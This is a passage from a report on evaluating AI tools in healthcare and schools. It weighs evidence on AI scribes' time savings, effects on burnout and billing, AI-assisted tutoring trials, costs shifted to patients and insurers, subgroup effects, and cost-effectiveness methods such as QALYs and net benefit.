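The $544 is what the hospital already pays for those hours, while the $167 is what extra or better-documented visits would bring in at 2025 rates for Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Part of the $167 may come from billing the same visits at a higher rate, which would cost whoever pays the bill more. Still, the gap between the two amounts shows how little of the freed time became income. If a visit takes half an hour, 0.49 extra visits a week used about 15 of the 50 minutes. Less after-hours work may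 account for another 12, though that estimate could be due to chance. Nobody measured how the other 23 or so were used.

Comparing specialties also shows that clinicians who saved more time did not necessarily see more patients. Primary care clinicians saved 25 minutes of record time per 8 scheduled hours, two and a half times as much as clinicians in medical specialties. But their visits rose by only 0.18 a week, compared with 0.67 in medical specialties, and the primary care increase was well within chance. None of the five systems had required clinicians with a scribe to book more patients, and many in primary care may have used the time to catch up.

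Whether the scribe pays for itself depends mostly on the share of saved time that is put to valued use. Suppose the licence, training and extra review cost $250 a month per clinician.

| Share of freed time put to valued use | Value of that time | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $544 | $294 |
| 50% | $272 | $22 |
| 25% | $136 | −$114 |

The scribe breaks even when clinicians put 46 per cent of the time it saves to good use. In cash, the hospital would lose $83 a month per clinician ($167 − $250), before paying for any staff or supplies that the extra visits need. A finance director and a medical director could therefore disagree about the purchase without either being wrong.

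A hospital that wants to turn saved staff time into cash has to plan how to do it. If 45 clinicians each save 50 minutes a week, they free up 37.5 hours, the equivalent of one full-time post, but the hospital can't cut a post because the saved time is spread across all 45 people. It could lengthen clinics by one appointment a week, stop hiring human scribes, or reduce any paid overtime.

### Exhaustion

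The main benefit of AI scribes may be rest for doctors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 238 doctors in 14 specialties received one of two products, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or neither, for two months. Doctors given a scribe used it in only about three visits in ten. Compared with the control group, time on notes fell by 9.5 per cent with Nabla (interval 1.8 to 17.2) and by 1.7 per cent with DAX, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two intervals overlap considerably, so the trial is only modest evidence that Nabla is the better product. Still, a saving measured with one scribe may not carry over to another.

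Doctors with DAX did not clearly save time, but they reported less exhaustion (0.32 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4) and a lighter workload than the control group. Nabla's scores were similar but slightly less certain. Measuring only time would have made DAX look like a failure. However, the survey scores may be biased, because the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have been given something they wanted may answer a survey more positively.

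A trial led from the University of Wisconsin had similar results. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes how 66 clinicians began using a scribe at different times, in random order, over 24 weeks. Their score for exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale, and they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. After-hours work fell by half an hour a day, which is odd because it exceeds the total time saved on notes. This reduction was no longer clear when the researchers removed the most extreme 3 per cent of daily records, because a few very long evenings had produced it. Evaluators should run this kind of check on any average of working time.

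Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such modest time savings probably can't explain all of the fall in burnout that other studies report. Doctors may find it less tiring to correct a draft than to write one, or to talk to a patient without trying to remember everything. A hospital that buys scribes to help its doctors should measure exhaustion directly and count resignations. Keeping a doctor saves the cost of recruiting another, which is a cash-releasing saving, but none of these studies was long enough to show it.

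### Teachers' planning time

There is less research on teachers' time. *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation*, by Roy, Poet and colleagues, reports the best-known trial, which took place in England in 2024 with models that are now old. The study was for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, and randomised 68 secondary schools with 259 science teachers. Half of the schools received a guide to planning lessons with ChatGPT, while teachers in the others agreed to plan without generative AI. Teachers in the ChatGPT group recorded spending 56 minutes a week preparing lessons for the classes in the study, compared with 82 minutes in the other group, a saving of 25 minutes, or 31 per cent. A panel reviewed a sample of the lesson materials without knowing how teachers had made them, and saw no difference in quality.

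*Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a newer survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, reported that American teachers who used AI at least once a week estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, 14 times the saving in the English trial. Some of the difference is real, because the survey covered marking, emails and paperwork as well as planning, for all of a teacher's classes, and the teachers used better models. But a school should not plan its timetable around 5.9 hours, because these were the most frequent users and they estimated their own savings with no comparison group, the same method that produced the NHS figure of 43 minutes.

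Almost none of this time saves the school money. Schools pay teachers a salary, and much planning happens in the evening, so the teacher benefits first. Pupils benefit if the teacher spends the time on them or stays in the profession longer. If a head teacher responds by adding another class to every teacher's timetable, the school will save money but probably lose any gain in morale.

Staff time should also include the time spent checking the AI's output. A teacher may barely glance at a worksheet from a colleague she trusts, but she needs to read one from a chatbot line by line. Teachers who record their time should therefore start timing when they open the chatbot and stop when the lesson is ready to teach.

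### Tutors who work with an AI

AI can either help a human tutor teach better or let her teach more pupils. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* compares a trial of each approach.

Tutor CoPilot, the assistant behind the gain of 4 percentage points in topic mastery mentioned earlier, suggests three replies during a live text chat. The tutor picks one, edits it or asks for more. Pupils of lower-rated and less experienced tutors gained up to 9 points. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, who built it, estimate that it costs $20 per tutor per year, based on tutors' usage in the trial. That excludes what a school district would pay to install it and train people.

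Tutor CoPilot is a small failure if labour cost is the only measure, because each tutor still teaches one pupil at a time and now costs $20 more a year. But it looks like very good value when measured by the cost of each pupil who masters a topic. If a tutor teaches 20 pupils in a year, a gain of 4 percentage points means 0.8 more pupils master any given topic, and the $20 covers all of the year's topics.

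The other trial had human tutors supervise an AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat. A human tutor wrote every message in some chats. In the others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each message, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

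The 17 tutors approved 76.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no edits or a change of one or two characters, often to delete an emoji. Their larger edits typically changed a few words. The most common reason for an edit was pace (44 per cent), because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 20 per cent of edits changed the tone. A later review of the drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

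On the first question of the next topic, 66.2 per cent of pupils answered correctly after a chat with LearnLM, 60.7 per cent after a chat with a human alone and 56.2 per cent after a hint. The interval for the difference between the two kinds of chat runs from 1.4 points worse with LearnLM to 12.4 points better, so LearnLM may not be an improvement, but it is unlikely to be much worse.

The pass rate does not measure labour, so it does not show that the software could do three-quarters of the tutor's job. Suppose a tutor takes 60 seconds to write a message herself. With drafts, she spends 15 seconds reading each one and another 45 seconds fixing each of the 23.6 per cent that need it, an average of 26 seconds per message. She could then handle more than twice as many messages. But if careful reading takes 40 seconds, the average is 51 seconds, and the number of messages she can handle rises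 by less than a fifth. The pass rate is the same in both cases. It would also rise if a tired tutor with six chats open stopped reading the drafts properly.

Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. Tutors are well placed to judge this, but the trial's main results compare learning, not the number of pupils per tutor or the cost per pupil. A tutoring company could measure this fairly easily by recording paid tutor hours and completed chats, and having a second tutor check a sample of the approved messages.

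The trial did not test whether the company could do without the supervisor, because no group of pupils received all of LearnLM's drafts uncorrected. Tutors corrected nearly a quarter of the drafts before pupils saw them, largely to stop pupils from getting fed up and leaving. Stanford SCALE nevertheless takes the results to suggest that AI can work as a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

### Whether cheaper labour is a benefit

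So far a lower labour cost has counted as a gain, provided the saving is real. The case for this is strong wherever people go without a service because staff are scarce or expensive. Suppose a school has £5,000 for tutoring at £25 an hour. That buys 200 hours, enough for 20 pupils to have ten hours each. If a tutor can supervise three chats at once, the same money reaches 60 pupils. Even if each pupil learned only 80 per cent as much, their total learning would equal that of 48 pupils tutored one to one, more than double the original 20. If the school kept one-to-one tutoring because human attention is better, 40 of the 60 pupils would get no tutoring.

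Much professional work also involves no contact with the person it serves. Earlier results from the MASAI trial of breast screening showed a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload, and a woman loses no human contact when one radiologist reads her scan instead of two. If the cancers are still found, there seems to be little reason to bring back the second reading.

But the 20 pupils who used to have a tutor to themselves are worse off in this example, and the total doesn't show this. In many services, contact with staff is also part of what people come for. One of the LearnLM tutors said that she liked to greet a pupil she had helped twice before, which the model could not do because it had no information about past sessions. When a nurse sits with a frightened patient for ten minutes, the accounts record only the cost of her time. If a hospital removes those minutes and the patient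 recovers just as quickly, labour cost falls and the count of successful outcomes stays the same, but the patient has lost the nurse's company.

Defenders of automation reply that AI can increase staff's contact with patients and students by taking over the typing, which is plausible for AI scribes. This depends on managers not using the saved time for other purposes, and a log of time spent on notes would be the same either way.

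How much people value human contact is partly a question of fact, but these trials provide little evidence on it. Only 27 pupils answered the LearnLM survey, and the researchers used it to compare chats against hints, not human chats against supervised ones. Preferences probably vary a great deal. A teenager embarrassed about fractions may prefer software, while an old man who lives alone may look forward to the district nurse's visits more for her company than for the change of dressing.

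Labour cost seems best treated as the price of a service, not a benefit in itself. An organisation should report it per pupil taught to a given standard or per patient treated, so that cutting the service does not look like efficiency. Where contact matters to the people served, face-to-face minutes can be a guardrail indicator, with a limit that patients or parents help set. A clinic that uses scribes could time a sample of consultations before and after the launch, and ask patients whether the doctor seemed rushed.

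## Costs and benefits that fall on other people

Licence fees and saved hours affect the hospital or school that buys an AI tool, but other people can gain or lose more than the buyer does. An evaluation's perspective is its choice of whose costs and benefits to count: the provider's, the payer's or everyone's.

Suppose an AI scribe costs a hospital $250 a month per clinician, saves time worth $272, and leads to $400 of extra billing for the same visits. The hospital gains $422, while insurers and patients pay $400 more for the same care. If the evaluation counts all three groups, the $400 cancels out because it only moves from insurers and patients to the hospital, and the total gain is $22. If the saved time were worth only $200, the hospital would still gain $350, but the three groups together would lose $50.

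Subscriptions to commercial AI scribes cost from $99 to more than $600 per physician per month, according to *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, and there are other costs besides the subscription.

| Who | What they may gain | What they may pay or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Less typing, less exhaustion | Time spent checking drafts |
| The hospital | More revenue, fewer resignations | Subscription, training, audits |
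| Patients | A doctor who looks at them, a fuller record | A share of higher bills, higher premiums, errors in the record |
| Insurers | Better information about patients' illnesses | Higher payments, more claims to check |
| Employers and taxpayers | Little directly | Higher premiums and public spending |
| Clinics without a scribe | Nothing | Lower payments if insurers cut rates for everyone |

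### How fuller notes raise the bill

American insurers pay for office visits by level, and pay more for more complicated problems. Since 2021, the level has depended on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. Say a woman comes in about her blood pressure, and the doctor renews her prescription and also reviews her diabetes. If he writes up only the blood pressure, the note supports the third of five levels, but if an AI scribe also records the diabetes discussion, the note can support the fourth. The doctor has done the same work in both cases, and the higher level may well be correct.

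Billing a visit one level higher brings in perhaps $10 to $40 more. If a clinic with 10,000 visits a year bills a tenth of them one level higher, at $30 more each, it earns an extra $30,000. If patients pay 20 per cent of their bills, they would pay $6,000 of this and insurers the other $24,000. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which reports on a workshop of hospitals, insurers and technology companies, points out that patients can also pay indirectly, because insurers raise premiums when they expect higher bills.

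Insurers usually pay one amount for a hospital stay, based on the main diagnosis and any others that complicate it. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of a stroke patient whose record also lists kidney disease. Software can search a patient's whole chart for such secondary diagnoses, which few human coders have time to do.

*Policy brief*, an academic commentary on AI scribes, describes how suppliers used to advertise them as a way to save doctors' time and now advertise them as a way to raise revenue.

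### The insurers' figures

The largest estimates of the extra cost come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about one in three Americans. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), researchers at the association's data partner, analysed claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent in the tenth of hospitals where coding changed most, and from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent in the rest.

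To see whether care had changed too, the researchers looked at how often women giving birth were diagnosed with anaemia caused by heavy bleeding, and how often they received blood transfusions, a common treatment for it. They called a hospital "high-growth" if its rate of this diagnosis had risen by more than 30 per cent.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
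| High-growth hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| High-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusion rates at the high-growth hospitals rose by half, although Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusion rates as relatively flat. The diagnosis became three times as common there, and about 21 more women received it for every additional woman who had a transfusion.

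That ratio doesn't prove that the new diagnoses were wrong. Shawn Stack objects in *Payer study* (2026), published by HFMA, a professional body for hospital finance staff, that doctors often manage this anaemia with iron or observation. If a hospital used to record only the worst cases and now records mild ones as well, transfusions per diagnosis will fall even if every diagnosis is correct. Comparing the high-growth hospitals with the others is a better check. The high-growth hospitals started well below the others, so their rise from 4 to about 8 per cent could easily be an overdue correction. Their further rise to 12.3 per cent is harder to explain, because their transfusion rate was almost the same as the other hospitals'.

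One insurer audited maternity records at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20 per cent of the cases met established clinical criteria. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 per cent of the system's maternity patients had a diagnosis that met the criteria, so most of the rise was probably due to error. This is the strongest evidence in the analysis, but the insurer had picked an extreme case and had a financial interest in the result.

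The estimates of total cost are much weaker. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates extra nationwide spending at about $2.3 billion, made up of $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. It does not explain how the researchers reached either number. The maternity analysis can't support the outpatient figure, and it attributes only about $22 million to the anaemia diagnosis at the hospitals it studied. For hospital stays in general, Wennberg and colleagues compared actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex cases had stayed at its earlier level. This method counts every increase in complex cases as a change in coding, including any increase caused by sicker patients.

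A second analysis, published in September 2026, estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to the costs of Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers between 2023 and 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), about 70 per cent of this came from secondary diagnoses, some of which can rest on a single laboratory result. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association conceded that some of the change may be correct coding, but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely. Upcoding means billing for a more serious condition or a more complex service than the patient's case supports.

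The maternity analysis also did not identify which hospitals used AI. Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from timing, surveys and suppliers' press releases. They cite earlier research that found hospitals increasingly coded patients as severely ill between 2012 and 2019, before the current tools existed. AI may have sped up this trend, but other changes at the same hospitals, such as new coding staff or consultants, could have had the same effect.

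### Visit levels after scribes arrive

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* studied six large health systems that had publicly announced using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, 80 per cent of new patients' visits were billed at those levels by 2024.

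Most of those years came before scribes were widespread, and the period includes the 2021 rule change. The study had no comparison group, and the company's earlier research found visit levels rising across all kinds of outpatient care. The six systems therefore provide very little evidence about how much scribes contributed.

Trilliant Health argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would need a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their suppliers. That seems right about fraud, but overbilling can happen without anyone intending it. If a popular program suggests the highest billing level a note could support, and busy doctors accept the suggestion, bills will rise at every hospital that uses it.

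Independent researchers have produced better evidence. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), of whom 698 adopted a scribe. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes among adopters with changes among the rest, which should largely remove the effects of the 2021 rules and an ageing population. They measured productivity in relative value units, which American payers use to set the price of a service. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week (interval 0.86 to 2.75), worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and saw 0.80 more patients a week (0.05 to 1.56).

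UCSF puts these increases at 5.8 per cent for units billed and 2.8 per cent for visits. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients, which paid for care that somebody received, and half came from charging more per visit. The higher charge amounts to only about $1.30 per visit, but it is disputed, and Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether it reflected additional services, more accurate coding or upcoding. The physicians had chosen whether to use a scribe, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

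Insurers rejected the adopters' claims no more often than before. According to UCSF, this suggests the notes met insurers' standards, but insurers may pay a claim without checking it against the patient's record.

Suppliers' figures are several times higher than the other estimates. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites an increase of $1,004 a month per provider at one hospital system, from a report on the products of Suki, a scribe company. The UCSF estimate is about $254 a month, and the study of five health systems described earlier found $167. A hospital should budget on the lower figures, and an insurer forecasting costs should probably start from them too.

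### What the data cannot separate

Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that the population is ageing, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals and that coding rules have changed. It also says that AI makes records more accurate and that staff remain legally responsible for the codes. As evidence that patients are sicker, it reports that hospitals' case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill patients are, rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate that index from the same coded diagnoses, so more thorough coding raises it, just as it distorts risk adjustment. An ageing population also cannot explain the maternity figures.

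The association has a stronger case about the insurers' own interests. The US government pays private Medicare insurers more for members who appear sicker, and an official advisory body reported in 2025 that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to them. The same insurers can gain by recording more illness when the government pays them and less when they pay a hospital. This incentive is a good reason to want independent data, but it does not mean the hospitals' coding is correct.

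Three explanations could each produce a rise in recorded diagnoses.

| Explanation | Blood tests and other measurements | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients are sicker | Worse than before | More |
| Earlier records left illnesses out | Unchanged, and they support the added diagnoses | Unchanged |
| New records overstate illness | Unchanged, and they do not support the added diagnoses | Unchanged |

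Insurance claims list diagnoses and treatments but generally not test results, so they can help distinguish the first explanation from the others, but not the second from the third. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, told a conference that the truth is "probably somewhere in between" more complex care and higher spending on the same care.

A hospital could separate them by giving scribes to randomly chosen clinicians and having independent coders, who have not seen the bill, assign levels to a sample of visits from recordings and test results. Trilliant Health says that scribes have made such audits easy because they create a digital record of every visit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is less optimistic. In its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), it warns that some products do not keep recordings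 or transcripts. It found few independent studies of accuracy and calls the overall effect on health spending uncertain. Hospitals can address part of this problem by writing contracts that require the supplier to keep a random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, for outside review.

An accurate diagnosis can cost payers more without helping the patient. If a hospital correctly records mild anaemia but gives the same care as before, it receives more money. Payment rates were set on the assumption that hospitals would leave some illnesses out of their records, so regulators may need to lower the rates as records become more complete. A better record can also improve a patient's later care, or direct money to clinics whose patients are sicker than their old records showed. Evaluators should check whether these benefits occur.

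Some insurers, without waiting for better evidence, now use software to pay certain high-level visits at a lower rate, a practice known as downcoding. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Sharing insights on medical claims accuracy* reports that the company found unusual billing patterns at 14 per cent of providers between April and December 2025 and adjusted 1 per cent of all claims, although it does not accuse anyone of fraud. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that broad payment cuts could hurt providers that never had AI scribes. These providers are more often small, rural or independent, and they could lose income because of scribes that others bought.

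Premiums are likely to rise before any savings from AI appear. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy PwC that employers' medical costs will grow by 9 per cent next year, with AI documentation among the largest causes. Hughes's *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid, also expects AI to raise billing costs but thinks later savings will justify the increase. Both are predictions, and nobody has yet measured the savings Oz expects.

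### Time that no payroll records

Billing records show who paid, but the time patients and parents spend usually goes unrecorded. Suppose a clinic replaces its telephone line with a chatbot and saves a receptionist three minutes on each of 400 calls a week. This frees 20 hours of the receptionist's time, worth £300 at £15 an hour. If each caller spends six minutes longer explaining the problem to the chatbot, patients lose 40 hours. If their time is worth more than £7.50 an hour, the change costs more than it saves.

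A calculation based on staff time can also leave out benefits to patients. If an AI system helps a hospital to scan a patient on the same day as her X-ray, she avoids a second journey and a second morning off work.

AI tutors can shift work to parents, who may have to fix a login, keep a child on task or explain a confusing answer. If 200 families each spend 15 minutes a week on this, the total is 50 hours, more than a full-time job. In the reading trials described earlier, many pupils never opened the program when working alone. Schools that want pupils to use such a program at home are relying on parents to do what the trials' paid helpers did. Some parents can't, because they work in the evening or don't read the language of the lessons.

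An evaluator can measure this time by asking a random sample of patients or parents to keep a short diary of travel, waiting, forms, calls and help given at home for two weeks, with and without the tool. Reporting the result in hours avoids the difficult choice of how to price them. If the evaluator needs a price, one hourly rate for everybody is fairer than actual wages, which would make a lawyer's wait count for more than a cleaner's and a pensioner's count for nothing.

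Work can also move to staff in another department or organisation. American doctors often need an insurer's approval before they give a treatment, and both sides now use AI to write or assess the requests. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites an estimate that each exchange costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. If an exchange costs the two sides $70 in total, 1,000 requests that each take one exchange cost $70,000. If AI cuts the cost of an exchange by 40 per cent, to $42, but the average request then takes two exchanges, the total rises to $84,000, even though each side could truthfully report a 40 per cent saving per exchange.

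Some workshop participants had seen this kind of automated back-and-forth. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing," one provider complained. The institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost of a claim once the price of the software was included. This evidence comes from a private discussion rather than a trial, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

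False alarms also burden other people. Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 50 of them have cancer. If screening correctly clears 98.5 per cent of the healthy women, it recalls 149 of them unnecessarily. If a new program lowers that share to 97.5 per cent, it recalls 249. At £200 for each follow-up appointment, the additional 100 recalls cost the assessment clinic £20,000. At half a day each, they also take up 50 days of the women's time, and they cause worry. If the program saves radiologists 100 hours at £120 an hour, the reading department can report a saving of £12,000 while the hospital as a whole loses £8,000.

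In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI than without it. A hospital cannot assume that another program will do as well. It should follow everyone the program flags for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and count all the resulting scans, biopsies and appointments, including those that find nothing. Comparing this count with the same count in a group without AI shows how many the AI caused.

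### Results by group

Even a complete total can fail to show who gains and who loses. In the made-up school below, 70 pupils begin the year with higher marks and 30 with lower marks. The table compares their July results with and without an AI tutor.

| Pupils | September | July without the tutor | July with the tutor | Effect of the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with higher marks | 60 | 62 | 68 | +6 |
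| 30 with lower marks | 40 | 43 | 41 | −2 |
| All 100 | 54 | 56.3 | 59.9 | +3.6 |

The school can report that the AI tutor raised marks by an average of 3.6, even though it set the weaker pupils back. The tutor also widened the gap between weaker and stronger pupils to 27 marks, from the 19 it would otherwise have been. The school could miss the harm even if it looked at each group separately, because the weaker pupils' marks still rose from 40 to 41 over the year. It would see that they should have reached 43 only by comparing them with similar pupils who had no tutor.

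The gap between stronger and weaker pupils can widen without anyone losing. In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more from Gemini, but pupils who started somewhat below average probably gained a little too. A school might accept that result and give the weaker pupils extra help, but it should not keep using a tutor that lowers their marks. An evaluation therefore needs to report the effect on each group as well as the gap between them.

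For an AI tutor, prior attainment is the most important way to divide the results, since pupils who already know the basics are better able to ask useful questions and notice wrong answers. Language matters for any tool that uses speech or text. An AI scribe may work well for most patients but produce poor notes when someone has a strong accent or speaks through an interpreter. Income affects whether a family has a quiet room and a reliable connection, and how hard it is to pay a larger medical bill. Severity of illness matters because a tool that suits patients with one simple problem may fail those with six, who have the most to lose. These groups overlap. An indicator can also disadvantage a group before anyone calculates an average, as using spending to represent need did for Black patients.

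Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for patients' race, insurance, illnesses and need for an interpreter, which made their comparison of physicians fairer. But the result is one average effect on billing, which does not show whose bills rose. Patients with several chronic conditions seem the most likely to have a longer list of diagnoses after their doctor starts using a scribe, and they also visit the doctor most often.

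Results for small groups are imprecise. If the school gave the tutor to a random half of its 30 weaker pupils, and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 marks, the interval around the two-mark loss would extend about 11 marks in each direction. If 40 similar schools pooled their results, they would have 1,200 such pupils, and the interval would extend about 1.7 marks in each direction, narrow enough to detect the loss. Schools can pool their results only if each one publishes its result for the group, the number of pupils and the spread of their scores, even when its own result is inconclusive.

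## Combining the indicators into a decision

The results of a finished evaluation rarely all support the same decision. A clinic may find that an AI tool probably prevents a few treatment failures, costs more than expected and frees staff time that nobody has yet used. To choose whether to buy the tool, somebody has to decide how much of one result is worth giving up for another, even if the clinic measures more.

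### A table, a set of limits or a single number

One approach is to put every result in a table and use judgement. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth paying for, calls this cost-consequence analysis when the table lists costs and outcomes separately, without weighting them or adding them up. The framework by two emergency physicians described earlier suits this approach because, according to Digital Health Insights, it groups results into patient care, staff experience, operations, finances, and education and research.

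A table can include outcomes that nobody knows how to price, such as whether patients feel listened to, and readers who disagree about what matters can apply their own weights. But a committee that already wants the tool can focus on the rows that favour it, and this bias is hard to prove. A long table can also mislead by listing one benefit several times, as may happen when minutes per note, notes per hour and after-hours work each have a row.

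A main outcome with guardrails leaves less room for this, because the organisation fixes the rule before it sees the results. It buys the tool if the main outcome improves enough and no guardrail breaches its limit. In the earlier example, the AI tutor raised average marks by 3.6 but lowered the weaker pupils' marks by 2, so a guardrail on the weaker pupils' marks would stop the purchase. The drawback is that a tool fails if it breaches any limit even slightly, however large its benefits. A good tool can also fail by chance. If a harmless tool has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent guardrail tests, it has only a 59 per cent chance of passing them all.

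The third option is to convert everything into one unit, either money or health, and add it up. This forces people to state how much a prevented treatment failure is worth compared with an hour of a nurse's time. It also lets a hospital compare an AI tool with a second scanner or two more nurses. But the total can look exact even when it is based on guesses, and anything that hasn't been given a value usually counts as zero.

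Large purchases seem to justify using all three methods. The organisation can calculate a single value, publish the table behind it, and keep guardrails for the few harms it would not accept however large the benefit.

### QALYs, cost-effectiveness ratios and net benefit

In health care the usual single unit is the QALY, one year of life in full health or its equivalent. NICE prefers to measure adults' quality of life with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. As NICE explains, researchers turn the answers into a single "utility value" using a formula based on how members of the public rate different states of health. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0. Ten years at 0.7 equal 7 QALYs, and an illness that lowers someone's score by 0.3 for two months causes a loss of 0.05 QALYs (0.3 × 2 ÷ 12).

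NICE gives less weight to later costs and health effects, reducing both by 3.5 per cent for each year of delay. A year of full health 20 years from now therefore counts as about half a QALY. This matters for screening, where most of the benefit comes long after the costs.

Two formulas compare the health gained with the money spent:

incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) = added cost ÷ QALYs gained

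net benefit = (value per QALY × QALYs gained) − added cost

A tool that costs £60,000 more than current care and gains 3 QALYs has an ICER of £20,000 per QALY. If a QALY is worth £25,000, its net benefit is £15,000. Net benefit is easier to use, because a beneficial tool and a harmful one can have the same negative ICER. A tool that saves £10,000 and gains one QALY has an ICER of −£10,000, and so does a tool that costs £10,000 and loses one. Their net benefits are £35,000 and −£35,000.

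The value per QALY comes from NICE's threshold, the most it will normally accept paying for one. On 1 April 2026 the standard range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*. The new range covers technology appraisals, which mostly assess medicines, and NICE expected only a few devices and digital products to go through them. NICE proposed extending the increase to the rest of its guidance, but was still waiting for the government to decide when it published answers to questions about the change, so many AI tools may still face the old range. They have benefited from a different change, as NICE's *Accelerating innovation* reports that devices no longer have to save money to be recommended for NHS use.

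### An invented clinic tool

The tool in this example and all its figures are invented. For every 10,000 patients, the tool prevents 50 treatment failures. Each failure would have lost a patient 0.05 QALYs, like the two-month illness above, so patients gain 2.5 QALYs in total, worth £62,500 at £25,000 each. The licence and the time spent reviewing the tool's work cost £70,000, or £7 per patient, far more than the $0.04 it cost to run AI Consult's model. The tool also frees 500 staff hours, which cost the clinic £50 each.

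| Share of freed hours put to valued use | Value of health gained | Value of staff time | Licence and review | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £62,500 | £0 | £70,000 | −£7,500 |
| 30% | £62,500 | £7,500 | £70,000 | £0 |
| 100% | £62,500 | £25,000 | £70,000 | £17,500 |

At 30 per cent, the added cost after subtracting the staff time is £62,500. Dividing this by 2.5 QALYs gives an ICER of £25,000, which equals the value placed on a QALY, so the net benefit is zero.

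The clinic does not know any of these figures for certain. The next table shows the effect of changing one at a time while the others keep their original values. The share of hours used stays at 30 per cent except when it is the figure being changed.

| Uncertain figure | Less favourable value | Net benefit | More favourable value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in treatment failures | 10 more | −£75,000 | 130 fewer | £100,000 |
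| QALYs lost per failure | 0.02 | −£37,500 | 0.10 | £62,500 |
| Value of a QALY | £20,000 | −£12,500 | £35,000 | £25,000 |
| Share of freed hours used | None | −£7,500 | All | £17,500 |

The net benefit depends most on the tool's effect on patients. Varying that effect changes the net benefit by £175,000, seven times as much as varying the use of staff time. Each prevented treatment failure is worth £1,250, so even if staff used every freed hour well, the tool would have to prevent 36 failures to cover its cost. A clinic that can afford one more study should count treatment failures instead of timing its staff.

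The range from 130 fewer failures to 10 more is realistic because it matches the interval in the AI Consult trial. So even after a trial with more than 9,000 patients, this clinic could not tell whether the tool was good value or a waste of money.

Net benefit can also be used to estimate how much a better trial would be worth. If the clinic buys the tool now, its expected net benefit is about zero, because the possible gains and losses roughly cancel out. If it could learn the true effect first, it would buy the tool only when the benefit exceeded the cost. Knowing the true effect would raise the expected net benefit to roughly £18,000 per 10,000 patients, assuming that the possible effects follow a bell curve centred on 50 fewer failures, with a 95 per cent interval as wide as the range above. A network with a million patients a year would gain up to £1.8 million a year, enough to justify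 a large trial. A single clinic would do better to wait for someone else's results. NICE applies similar reasoning when it asks for stronger evidence on technologies that will greatly affect NHS resources.

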